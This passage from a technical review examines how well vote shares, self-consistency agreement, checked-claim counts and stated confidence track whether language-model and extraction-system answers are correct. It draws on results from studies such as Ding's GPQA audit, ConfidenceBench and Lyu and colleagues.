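Each row covers a different set of outputs, so the table doesn't compare the two scores on equal terms. The samples are also small. With 17 errors in the first row and 26 in the second, the margin of error on each AUROC is around 0.13 to 0.15, and it is larger in the third row, which has only four errors. None of the three AUROCs can be distinguished from chance. The stated confidence was usually 0.95, so it was unlikely to rank the cases well.

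The composite was clearly worse than stated confidence as a probability. It averaged 0.29, while the majority vote was right in 75% of cases, so its ECE for the majority vote was at least 0.46. A stated confidence of 0.95 is about 11 points above the single run's accuracy.

No composite value reached the 0.70 needed to skip human review. Henry and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to *E*. Their prompt often failed to get the model to mark evidence as supporting a verdict other than a fault. When *E* is zero, the composite reaches 0.70 only if agreement on everything else is perfect.

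Voting also seemed to make the diagnoses themselves worse. The single run missed the fault in 22 of the 104 cases (21%) by answering "no fault" or "insufficient evidence". The majority vote missed it in 52 (50%). If three independent runs had each found the fault 79% of the time, a majority would have found it in nearly 90% of cases.

Henry and colleagues explain the result by saying that models tend to avoid committing to a fault when the evidence is subtle, and that voting amplifies this tendency. That is plausible, but voting wasn't the only difference in the comparison. The instructions for one of the three runs told the model to prefer abstaining if a cause was unproven. The program also grouped votes by both verdict and diagnosis. If one run called a fault "confirmed" and another called it "plausible", the program counted their votes separately, so two cautious runs could beat them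 or the vote could tie. The published results don't separate these causes.

The paper is also inconsistent about how often the right answer lost the vote. It states that at least one candidate had found the fault in each of the 52 cases, but it also describes cases in which all nine candidates agreed there was no fault.

The test has two limitations. First, every recording contained a real fault, so a program that always reported a fault would have missed none, and the test could not measure false alarms. Cautious voting might have looked better if the sample had included some healthy connections. Second, Claude Sonnet drafted the reference answers, and Claude Opus combined the drafts with the expert's notes. The full system uses models from the same two families, so its 4% error rate is probably too low.

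It is also unclear what the error rates in the table measure. The majority vote has a listed error rate of 25%, although it missed the fault in half the cases. "Correct" must therefore mean something other than the right verdict, probably that the cited frames matched the reference. In six of the 22 cases where the single run missed the fault, it cited exactly the right frames but still concluded that there was no fault.

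The weak result for stated confidence may not hold for newer models. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, asked GPT-5.5 to separately judge each answer option for 1,000 medical questions. GPT-5.5's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.085 and an AUROC of 0.69.

### Checked claims and evidence chains

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of a count. The researchers gave 528 prompts about chemical compounds and crystals to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A program extracted checkable claims from each answer, such as a molecular formula, and compared them with scientific databases. The researchers compared the "trust score", which is the share of checked claims that passed, with the confidence the models stated when asked afterwards.

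On the 958 answers that had both scores, the trust score had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for stated confidence. The trust score also helped tell right answers from wrong ones. On a separate half of the data, where 81% of the answers were correct, the raw trust score had a Brier score of 0.121, compared with 0.154 for a constant score of 0.81. It was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.111, but a correction fitted on labelled cases reduced the ECE to 0.060.

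This is the best result for a count over external evidence, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The databases used to check the claims also supplied the true answers, so a perfect check would have come close to reproducing those answers. Retrieved news articles are much weaker evidence. The advantage over stated confidence also depends on how the researchers asked the models for their confidence. When the models stated it together with the answer, the ECE of their stated confidence was 0.108 on a different set of 1,191 answers, about the same as the raw trust score's 0.111.

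Other systems use agreement as one signal among several. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) built a fact-checker that retrieves Wikipedia passages and generates 16 candidate verdicts from varying selections of them. Another model checks the candidates against the passages. The share of candidates that agree with the chosen verdict is one of seven inputs to a calibrator, which they fitted on 10,000 labelled claims.

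On FEVER, a large collection of claims about Wikipedia topics, an 8-billion-parameter model alone had an accuracy of 74.5%, an ECE of 0.014 and a Brier score of 0.095. In the full system, the same model's accuracy rose to 84.7% and its Brier score fell to 0.083, but its ECE improved only slightly, to 0.013. Removing the calibrator raised the Brier score to 0.161. The experiment doesn't isolate what the agreement share contributed.

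Some of the figures also can't be right. On a second dataset, Dixit and Pandey report an accuracy of 99.8%, an ECE of 0.008 and a Brier score of 0.073. That accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of at least 0.99 and a Brier score of at most about 0.012. The FEVER figures don't contradict each other this way, but they come from the same evaluation.

In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli and colleagues (2026) score each claim in an answer separately. They sample further answers from the same model, rather than using outside sources, and calculate the share that contain the claim. The final score is a weighted mix of this share and either the model's stated confidence or its word probabilities.

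For GPT-4o on trivia questions, the best mix gave the count all the weight. Its ECE was 0.006, compared with 0.090 for a baseline that used the word probabilities of the whole answer. But the baseline had a better Brier score (0.163 versus 0.208) and a better AUROC (0.765 versus 0.623). The comparison is rough because the mix scores claims and the baseline scores whole answers. The results still fit the pattern of a score that stays close to the average accuracy but does little to separate good answers from bad ones.

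On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the count did much worse. For three small models, the best mix was again the count alone, with an ECE between 0.376 and 0.506. The word-probability baseline had an ECE between 0.057 and 0.154 after a one-parameter correction fitted on labelled cases.

Abbasli and colleagues' table indicates that GPT-4o's confidence scores on these questions were too low. The average error rate as an evaluator accepts answers in order of confidence is only 0.002, so nearly all the answers must have counted as correct. The table also shows that the count had no weight in GPT-4o's score in that test. Both facts contradict their description of the model's ECE of 0.412 as a "consensus failure", in which the model confidently repeats false claims.

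The same holds for the three small models, whose average error rates were between 0.003 and 0.005. One possible reason is that a true claim needn't appear in every answer. If six of ten sampled answers mention it and four leave it out, its share is 0.6 even though no answer contradicts it.

In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested an agent that gathers evidence without counting it. The agent searches the web and scholarly papers, runs code where that helps, and then outputs a verdict and a confidence. It can also return "uncertain". Yang compared it with three simpler methods on 95 claims, using GPT-5.4 throughout.

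| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 96.8% | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 96.8% | 0.015 | 0.032 |
| Web search | 97.9% | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Evidence chain | 91.6% | 0.051 | 0.039 |

The evidence chain scores worst mostly because of how Yang treated abstentions. The agent answered "uncertain" on six claims, and each counted as an error. For the Brier score, each counted as a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.016 and accounts for nearly all of the gap to web search. The agent made two mistakes on the 89 claims it did answer, and web search made two on all 95. There are too few errors to tell which method is better calibrated, but the results show that stated confidence can be close to the truth on easy claims.

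Another approach is to split a claim into parts and verify each one. The share of verified parts is a poor measure of confidence in the whole claim, because the parts aren't votes on the same question. If a claim has four parts and one is false, the share is 0.75 but the claim is false. If each of the four parts is independently true with probability 0.9, the whole claim is true with probability 0.66. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) uses a language model to combine the verdicts on the parts, and leaves a comparison with fixed logical rules to future work.

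### Errors in the count and errors in the items

A score can be wrong because the rule combines correct item verdicts badly or because the item verdicts are wrong. Dong and colleagues give an example of both. Five extractors read eight web pages to find Barack Obama's nationality. Four pages give the USA, two give Kenya, which is false, and two give no nationality. The extractors make so many mistakes that they report the USA 12 times, Kenya 12 times and North America twice, so each country's vote share is 12/26, or 0.46.

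If every extractor had read every page correctly, the USA would have had four of the six pages, a share of 0.67, which would have broken the tie. But 0.67 still isn't the probability that Obama is American, because counting pages doesn't take into account how accurate such pages are.

VOTE's scores of 0.7 for seven agreeing provenances against three scattered ones and 1 for a single provenance are also counting errors, since one item is never enough for certainty. VOTE also miscounts when a property has several true values. If ten pages name one of a person's children and ten name another, each child gets a score of 0.5, although every page is right. ACCU and POPACCU share this defect because their probabilities also add up to one. Dong and colleagues examined 20 true facts to which the improved method had given a probability of 0. Thirteen got that score because the property had several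 true values, and the other seven involved values at different levels of detail, such as a city and its country.

The share in the chemistry study was similarly misleading because it included claims that didn't matter. Polat and colleagues set 52 tasks whose final answer depended on a checkable fact, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula. Of 205 failed checks they audited, 203 had no bearing on the answer. Even if those 203 checks had all been right, the failures would have lowered the trust score without making the answer any less likely to be correct.

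Many of the checks were wrong, however, and no rule for counting votes can correct that. When the program flagged a molecular formula as false, the formula was correct about half the time. For formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, it caught only 31% of the wrong values. An early version flagged 116 band gap values as false, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database contained calculated ones, which tend to be lower. Because the checks were deterministic, they repeated this mistake every time.

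Retrieval can also cause item errors. Dixit and Pandey reviewed 250 of their system's mistakes and found that the most common problem was poor retrieval, especially passages about the wrong person or thing. A model can read such a passage correctly and still cast an uninformative vote. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which measures disagreement between models and prompts on biomedical claims, warns that even when agreement on a verdict is high, the evidence for it can be incomplete or missing from the source.

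PROBE missed faults for two reasons. Sometimes a run found the fault, but the vote discarded its correct finding. In other cases, all nine candidates agreed that there was no fault, so no rule based on their verdicts could have found it. Claude Opus could recover these cases because it read the recording again.

For the web facts, item errors were the larger problem. In a random sample of 25 false facts, only one was stated on the page, and the extractors had produced the other 24 by misreading. They also repeated their misreadings across pages, so large tallies were less reliable than they looked. Only about 60% of facts with 100 provenances were true, and about 75% of those with 1,000. Among facts with equally many provenances, those found by at least eight extractors were on average 70% more accurate than those found by one.

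Better weights didn't remove these errors. Of the 20 supposedly false facts to which the improved method gave a probability of 1, eight were clearly wrong, and in all eight cases one or two extractors had made the same mistake on many pages.

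## How agreement among a model's repeated answers compares with the truth

A language model can repeat its own mistakes, just as an extractor can. If a program asks a model the same question 50 times and gets "1912" in 45 answers, the date may be right, or the model may consistently produce a wrong one. The self-consistency method samples several answers and takes the most frequent. Many systems report that answer's share of the votes, here 0.9, as a confidence score. The evidence items in that score are all the model's own answers, with none from an outside source.

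### What the vote share estimates

With enough samples, the vote share approaches the probability that the model gives its most likely answer. That probability depends on the model and its settings. Suppose a model gives a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", with odds of four to one for "yes", so the share is about 0.8. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds and raises the share to about 0.94, but the majority answer is still "yes" and is exactly as likely to be right as before.

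The share is calibrated only if favourite answers are right as often as the model gives them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how this can happen without anyone aiming for it. A base model is trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Suppose it gives its favourite answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Giving that answer slightly less often would improve its predictions, so training should already have removed the gap. But the model can easily learn this adjustment only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

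Nakkiran and colleagues proved one step of this argument and weaker versions of the others. They then tested its predictions in more than 650 experiments, with 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident. Much of that training rewards preferred answers instead of accurate prediction, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to produce calibrated models.

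With step-by-step reasoning, base models were instead underconfident on school maths problems. Their most frequent answer was almost always right but received only a modest share of the votes. Most people use models that have had further training, often with step-by-step reasoning as well, and calibration has to be measured for those models.

### Results with models from 2023

The best-known favourable evidence comes from Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*. They sampled 40 answers per question from eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on nine datasets that cover maths problems, multi-step questions, robot planning and family relationships. From each set of answers they calculated the vote share, the gap between the two leading answers, and an entropy score. They compared these measures with the model's stated confidence,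 the probability of the generated text, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

All three counts had better average Brier scores than the alternatives in almost every case. For comparison, the last column of this table gives the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's average accuracy. This score isn't in the paper but is calculated from the accuracies that Lyu and colleagues report.

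| Model | Vote share | Best alternative tested | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.179 | 0.186 |
| Llama 70B | 0.154 | 0.252 | 0.198 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.193 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.120 |

The vote share clearly beat the constant for Codex and Llama, did no better for GPT-4, and did worse for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It still had a practical advantage in 2024, because a developer needs labelled answers to find the right constant. But these models' stated confidence was easy to beat. Of the three counts, the vote share had the lowest Brier score for Codex and most of the open models, while the gap and the entropy score did slightly better for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had received, explains this difference, but they had no matched pair of models to test it.

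The averages also combine very different results across datasets. GPT-4's vote share had a Brier score of 0.010 on simple arithmetic problems but 0.443 on family relationships, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting 0.5. Its stated confidence did better than vote share on family relationships but was still poor, at 0.386. Taking more samples per question improved the scores, mostly up to about 15 or 20 samples.

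*Mirror-Consistency* reports similar variation in calibration. With 20 answers per question, GPT-3.5 Turbo's vote share had an ECE of 0.081 on one set of school maths problems and 0.044 on another. For Qwen-turbo, the figures were 0.154 and 0.196. Using the gap instead of the share raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors to 0.170 and 0.127 and lowered Qwen-turbo's to 0.127 and 0.173. The gap can never exceed the share, so it improves calibration when the share is too high and worsens it when the share is about right.

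Newer models have also given favourable results. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine small reasoning models on maths, science and trivia questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. Overall, answers that the models repeated more often were right more often. Zollo and colleagues still state that self-consistency, the rate at which a model repeats its answer, is not a probability of being correct. They split the possible calibration error into the error in estimating that rate and the difference between the rate and the accuracy. Taking more samples reduces only the first.

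### Ding's audit

The largest test on hard questions is much less favourable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 answers that 53 people from a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

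Each participant compared two conditions on the same questions: nano and mini, mini with and without instructions to reason step by step, or mini and GPT-4.1. Participants wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question in each condition, at temperature 1. Each set of 50 answers is one entry in the data. There are 5,300 entries on 394 questions, because several participants usually covered the same question.

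Ding compared the vote share with whether the majority answer was right. The rank correlation between them was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in order. The table gives the results for GPQA. Its row for mini without reasoning covers three groups of participants.

| Model | Accuracy | Average share | ECE | Entries with a share of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those |
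|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 0.76 | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51–52% | 0.80–0.83 | 0.30–0.33 | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 58% | 0.79 | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.89 | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other the most, but its majority answer was correct slightly less often than mini's. Keeping only the entries with at least 80% agreement would have lowered GPT-4.1's error rate only slightly, from 52% to 48% (95% interval 40% to 56%). For mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same filter reduced the error rate from 42% to 28%.

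In every row, the ECE is within about two percentage points of the average share minus the accuracy, so the miscalibration is mostly uniform overconfidence. Lowering all the shares by a fixed amount would remove much of it but would not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, all worse than the 0.25 obtained by always reporting a confidence of 0.5.

These figures have wide intervals, such as 0.07 to 0.33 for GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.20 on GPQA. They also come from models released in 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. The participants didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions from April 2025 and 20 answers per question. GPT-4.1 again had a higher average share than mini (0.89 against 0.82), and both were 48% accurate. The differences in ECE and correlation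 were in the same direction as before but too small to be conclusive.

The audit did not test GPT-4.1 with instructions to reason step by step, which gave mini its best accuracy and calibration. It also left out models trained specifically to reason. The 48% error rate is good evidence that errors can be frequent even when agreement is high, but it is weak evidence of how often a current reasoning model errs when its answers agree.

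Ding also compared the vote share with two elicited probabilities on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini:

| Score | Questions with a usable score | Correlation with correctness (95% interval) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 50 | 0.31 (0.05 to 0.57) | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 (−0.10 to 0.49) | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 50 | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) | 0.39 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order means little. Averaging the ranks of the signals gave a much lower ECE of 0.13, with a correlation of 0.30. The lower ECE may be partly automatic, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average 0.5 and about half of mini's answers on GPQA were right.

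### Why wrong answers agree

Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions may come from the position of the options. Ding gave 48 GPQA questions to mini and GPT-4.1, with the options in the original order and in two random orders, and collected 50 answers each time. A model that chooses an answer for its content should choose it in any position. Mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, although each letter was correct equally often. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, but the intervals overlap.

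Other errors recurred across participants and prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a confidently wrong result. Ding defines a result as confidently wrong when the share is at least 0.8 and at most 30% of the answers are correct. A few of these questions may have a wrong answer key.

To see whether another company's models behave similarly, Ding sampled ten answers per question from three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average share, 0.94, and an accuracy of 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time, and its share correlated more strongly with correctness (0.74, compared with 0.44 for Opus). Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 36% of Opus's and 20% of Sonnet's were wrong. The difference in accuracy is two questions, which is too small to establish that Sonnet is more accurate. Ding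 also could not control the temperature, and calls the check exploratory.

Models from different providers also shared errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got the same 15 of 46 questions wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model picked each letter when wrong, chance would produce about five matches. The result for Sonnet was similar, with ten matches out of 14, while Opus had six out of 12, which could be chance. Agreement between different companies' models is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, just as agreement between judges is when their errors are correlated.

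Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers follows from a model's fixed preference on each question. If a model chooses a wrong option 70% of the time, about 70% of independent samples will agree on it. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from other runs, used them to simulate independent votes, and compared agreement in the simulated wrong majorities with agreement in the real ones.

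In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In new, publicly available samples from five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks. So a model's preference for a wrong answer is enough to explain that answer's high share. The unexplained agreement in Ding's data may come from the participants' different prompts, since the new samples all used one prompt.

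Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's most common answer to a question can differ between two large sets of answers. With sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 mini, it differed in 40% of the pairs on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Even with at least 98% agreement, it differed in 17% of the GPQA pairs. Different prompts probably account for some of these changes.

### When voting lowers accuracy

Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, as Liu's analysis of repeated calls implies. Suppose the model picks the correct option with probability 0.3, one wrong option with probability 0.5 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. A single answer is right 30% of the time, but a vote of 64 answers is right only about 3% of the time.

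Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. A vote over 64 answers had lower expected accuracy than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

Average accuracy nevertheless rose with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. In the example, voting lowers accuracy by 27 points, but if the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 are swapped, it raises accuracy by about 47 points, so gains on a minority of questions can outweigh losses on many others. The high rate of harm also follows largely from the models' low accuracy. Qwen's majority answer was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and on nearly all of those a single answer would sometimes have been right. The study shows that voting can't correct a model on questions it usually gets wrong, but not that a user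 would have done better on average without voting.

The share was a poor guide to which majorities were right:

| Vote share | Qwen: questions | Qwen: majority right | Llama: questions | Llama: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Llama's top group has only 35 questions, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the other groups. With a single answer, Llama was barely more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, so its shares had little knowledge to reflect. Qwen's highest shares carry some information but are still badly overconfident, because answers with shares above 0.75 were right 52.5% of the time.

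Bahuguna then used agreement to decide when to take a larger vote. The program drew eight answers, accepted the majority if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of always using 64 answers, while the average number of samples fell to about 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama. Ding also reduced sampling in a simulation that stopped once a consensus had formed, using 60% fewer answers with the same error rate. Agreement works well for this purpose because the program only has to predict which answer will win the full vote, whether or not that answer is correct.

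### Difficulty, answer space and saturation

Much of the contrast between the favourable and unfavourable results comes from how hard the questions were. GPT-4 was right about 86% of the time on the datasets that Lyu and colleagues used, so a high vote share was usually justified. On the harder GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 48% but an average vote share of 0.89, which was not nearly low enough to reflect the difficulty.

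Stronger models should therefore have fewer errors among their high-agreement answers, but still some. Bahuguna cites a 2026 test of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, in which the models were right about nine times out of ten. When the testers reworded the questions, 60% of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, so about 6% of all questions had a consistent wrong answer. Even if every correct answer was also consistent, about one in 16 consistent answers would be wrong.

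The number of possible answers matters separately, because random errors coincide less often when there are more possible wrong answers. With four options, the winning share also can't fall below 0.25. In Ding's data, every model was less accurate on AIME than on GPQA, but its winning share correlated better with correctness on AIME. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. A large answer space still doesn't ensure calibration. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.30 on AIME, with an accuracy of 17%.

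A score also loses its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when nearly all its values are close to 1, which researchers call saturation. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had an agreement share of at least 0.8 on more than three quarters of their GPQA results, and both had lower correlations between agreement and correctness than the less consistent models, mini and Sonnet. Sending difficult questions to the most consistent model can then lower accuracy. In Ding's simulation, a program that passed low-agreement questions to a larger model reached an accuracy of at most 36%, while always using mini reached 40%.

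A saturated score can still be useful if some low values remain and they fall on wrong answers. Across the eight combinations of model, prompt and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues examined in the GPT-4.1 data, the AUROC of agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.85. Accuracy at the highest levels of agreement ranged from 42% to 83%. The same level of agreement can therefore correspond to very different accuracy, even within one family of models.

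### Agreement among long answers

Counting identical answers works for numbers and option letters but not for essays or computer programs. Ten correct programs will probably all differ in their text, which gives each a share of 0.1. The software therefore has to group answers that mean the same thing before counting them. Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to reduce longer answers to a short form and group them. Zollo and colleagues treated two answers to trivia and science questions as the same if each implied the other. A grouping mistake changes the share even if the model's answers are consistent.

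In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) measure agreement without sorting answers into explicit groups. Their method adds six special tokens after each answer and uses the model's internal response to them as a numerical summary of the answer's meaning. They trained the tokens so that answers with the same conclusion get similar summaries. The method compares ten answers in pairs, chooses the one most similar to the others, and uses that similarity as the confidence score.

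| Method | Competition maths, ECE | Trivia, ECE | Long factual answers, ECE | Programs, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share over identical answers | 0.076 | 0.044 | – | – |
| Similarity of learned summaries | 0.140 | 0.052 | 0.217 | 0.170 |
| Weighted word overlap | 0.315 | 0.675 | 0.349 | 0.316 |

The learned summaries are a clear improvement on word overlap, and they produce a score where exact counting can't. Oh and Lee describe the resulting confidence as well calibrated. That is generous for long answers, where the average errors of 17 and 22 percentage points are comparable to mini's error of 0.22 on GPQA with step-by-step reasoning. On maths, where both methods apply, the plain vote share had about half the error of the learned summaries. A similarity score is also less like a probability than a vote share is. Two programs with the same bug can have very similar summaries, and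 correct programs may have dissimilar ones if they solve the problem in different ways.

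## Probabilities elicited from the model, and how they compare with vote shares

A program can get a probability from the model instead of counting evidence items. In the auditor example, the model might read the six documents and output "yes, 90% sure".

### Ways to obtain a probability

| Method | What the program asks for | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | An answer and the probability, from 0 to 100, that it is correct | One text reply |
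| Word scale | An answer and a phrase such as "likely" or "almost certain" | One text reply, and a table that turns phrases into numbers |
| Several guesses | For example, four guesses with a probability for each | One text reply |
| P(True) | Whether a proposed answer is true; the score is the probability of the token "True" | Token probabilities, or many repeated calls |
| Answer probability | Only the answer; the score is the probability of its tokens | Token probabilities |

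Stated numbers, word scales and guesses are all forms of verbalised confidence, because the model writes its confidence as part of its text. Any service that returns text can provide them. The other two methods use the probabilities of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Many companies don't release these probabilities for their models.

The probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the question and the tokens before it:

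$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of one particular wording. "1912" and "in 1912" are the same answer, but each gets only part of the probability. Long answers also score low, because 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of 0.36. Questions with fixed options avoid both problems. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, the confidence in "A" is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

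P(True) avoids the problem of wording by showing the model the question and a proposed answer of any length, then asking whether the answer is true. If token probabilities are unavailable, the program can repeat this request and use the share of "True" replies.

### The early case for asking

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence that asking a model for its confidence works. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, they tested five models on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. They compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its answer. They estimated this baseline probability by sampling ten answers and taking the vote share of the most frequent one, because many of the models didn't provide token probabilities. Another language model decided which answers meant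 the same thing.

The table gives the ECE for two of the models:

| Score | GPT-3.5: trivia | Science | Misconceptions | GPT-4: trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share of ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 | – | – | – |
| One guess with a number | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with numbers | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
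| Words, values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Words, values from labelled questions | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Asking for one guess and a numerical probability gave a lower ECE than the vote share in every column, though much lower only on trivia. Asking for four guesses and using the most probable one gave an ECE on science questions about a quarter of the vote share's. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The word scales worked about as well as numbers. One version converted phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people. The other used how often answers given with each phrase were correct, so it needed labelled questions, unlike the other methods in the table.

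The advantage of elicited probabilities over vote shares was smaller on other measures and for other models. After a one-parameter correction to every score, GPT-4's vote share had a slightly better Brier score on trivia than its single stated number (0.077 against 0.084), but a much worse one on misconceptions (0.362 against 0.227). Claude 1's vote share was better on trivia by a wider margin (0.117 against 0.160) and also had the lower ECE on science questions.

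In tests by Lyu and colleagues a year later, vote shares did better than elicited probabilities, even for GPT-4. Many of their questions required several steps of reasoning, while most of the 2023 questions asked for a fact. That may explain much of the difference in results, because errors in step-by-step reasoning can differ between samples, while a model that misremembers a fact may give the same wrong answer in every sample.

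### Stated confidence in 15 models

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues found that the quality of stated confidence now depends heavily on the model. They wrote 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, word lookup and facts that the model can't know. One asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and another asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times and gave a probability each time.

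The last column of this table, which isn't in the paper, gives the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
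| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five of the 15 models did worse than a "calibrated-random baseline" of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses and reports 25% confidence. That baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. It is low because a guesser is wrong three times out of four and knows it. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. Against the constant in the table, only Flash-Lite is clearly worse, and Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five below the baseline, is clearly better.

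The best Brier scores are far below the constant's. But a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, which makes likely errors easier to separate from likely successes than in most real use. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nearly always gave a probability of about 25% or one between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions. It was also one of the newest Google models in the test, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. All 15 models now have successors.

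A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the two best models. More reasoning improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard setting. Its score at the high setting was 0.121, which differs from the standard score by less than the variation between runs.

Some replies contained no usable confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no valid answer in 18.7% of cases. Across the models, most failures were refusals to quote from copyrighted books. The evaluation scored each failure as a random guess with 25% confidence. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but developers of a working system would have to decide what to show the user in these cases.

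### Accuracy signals inside the model

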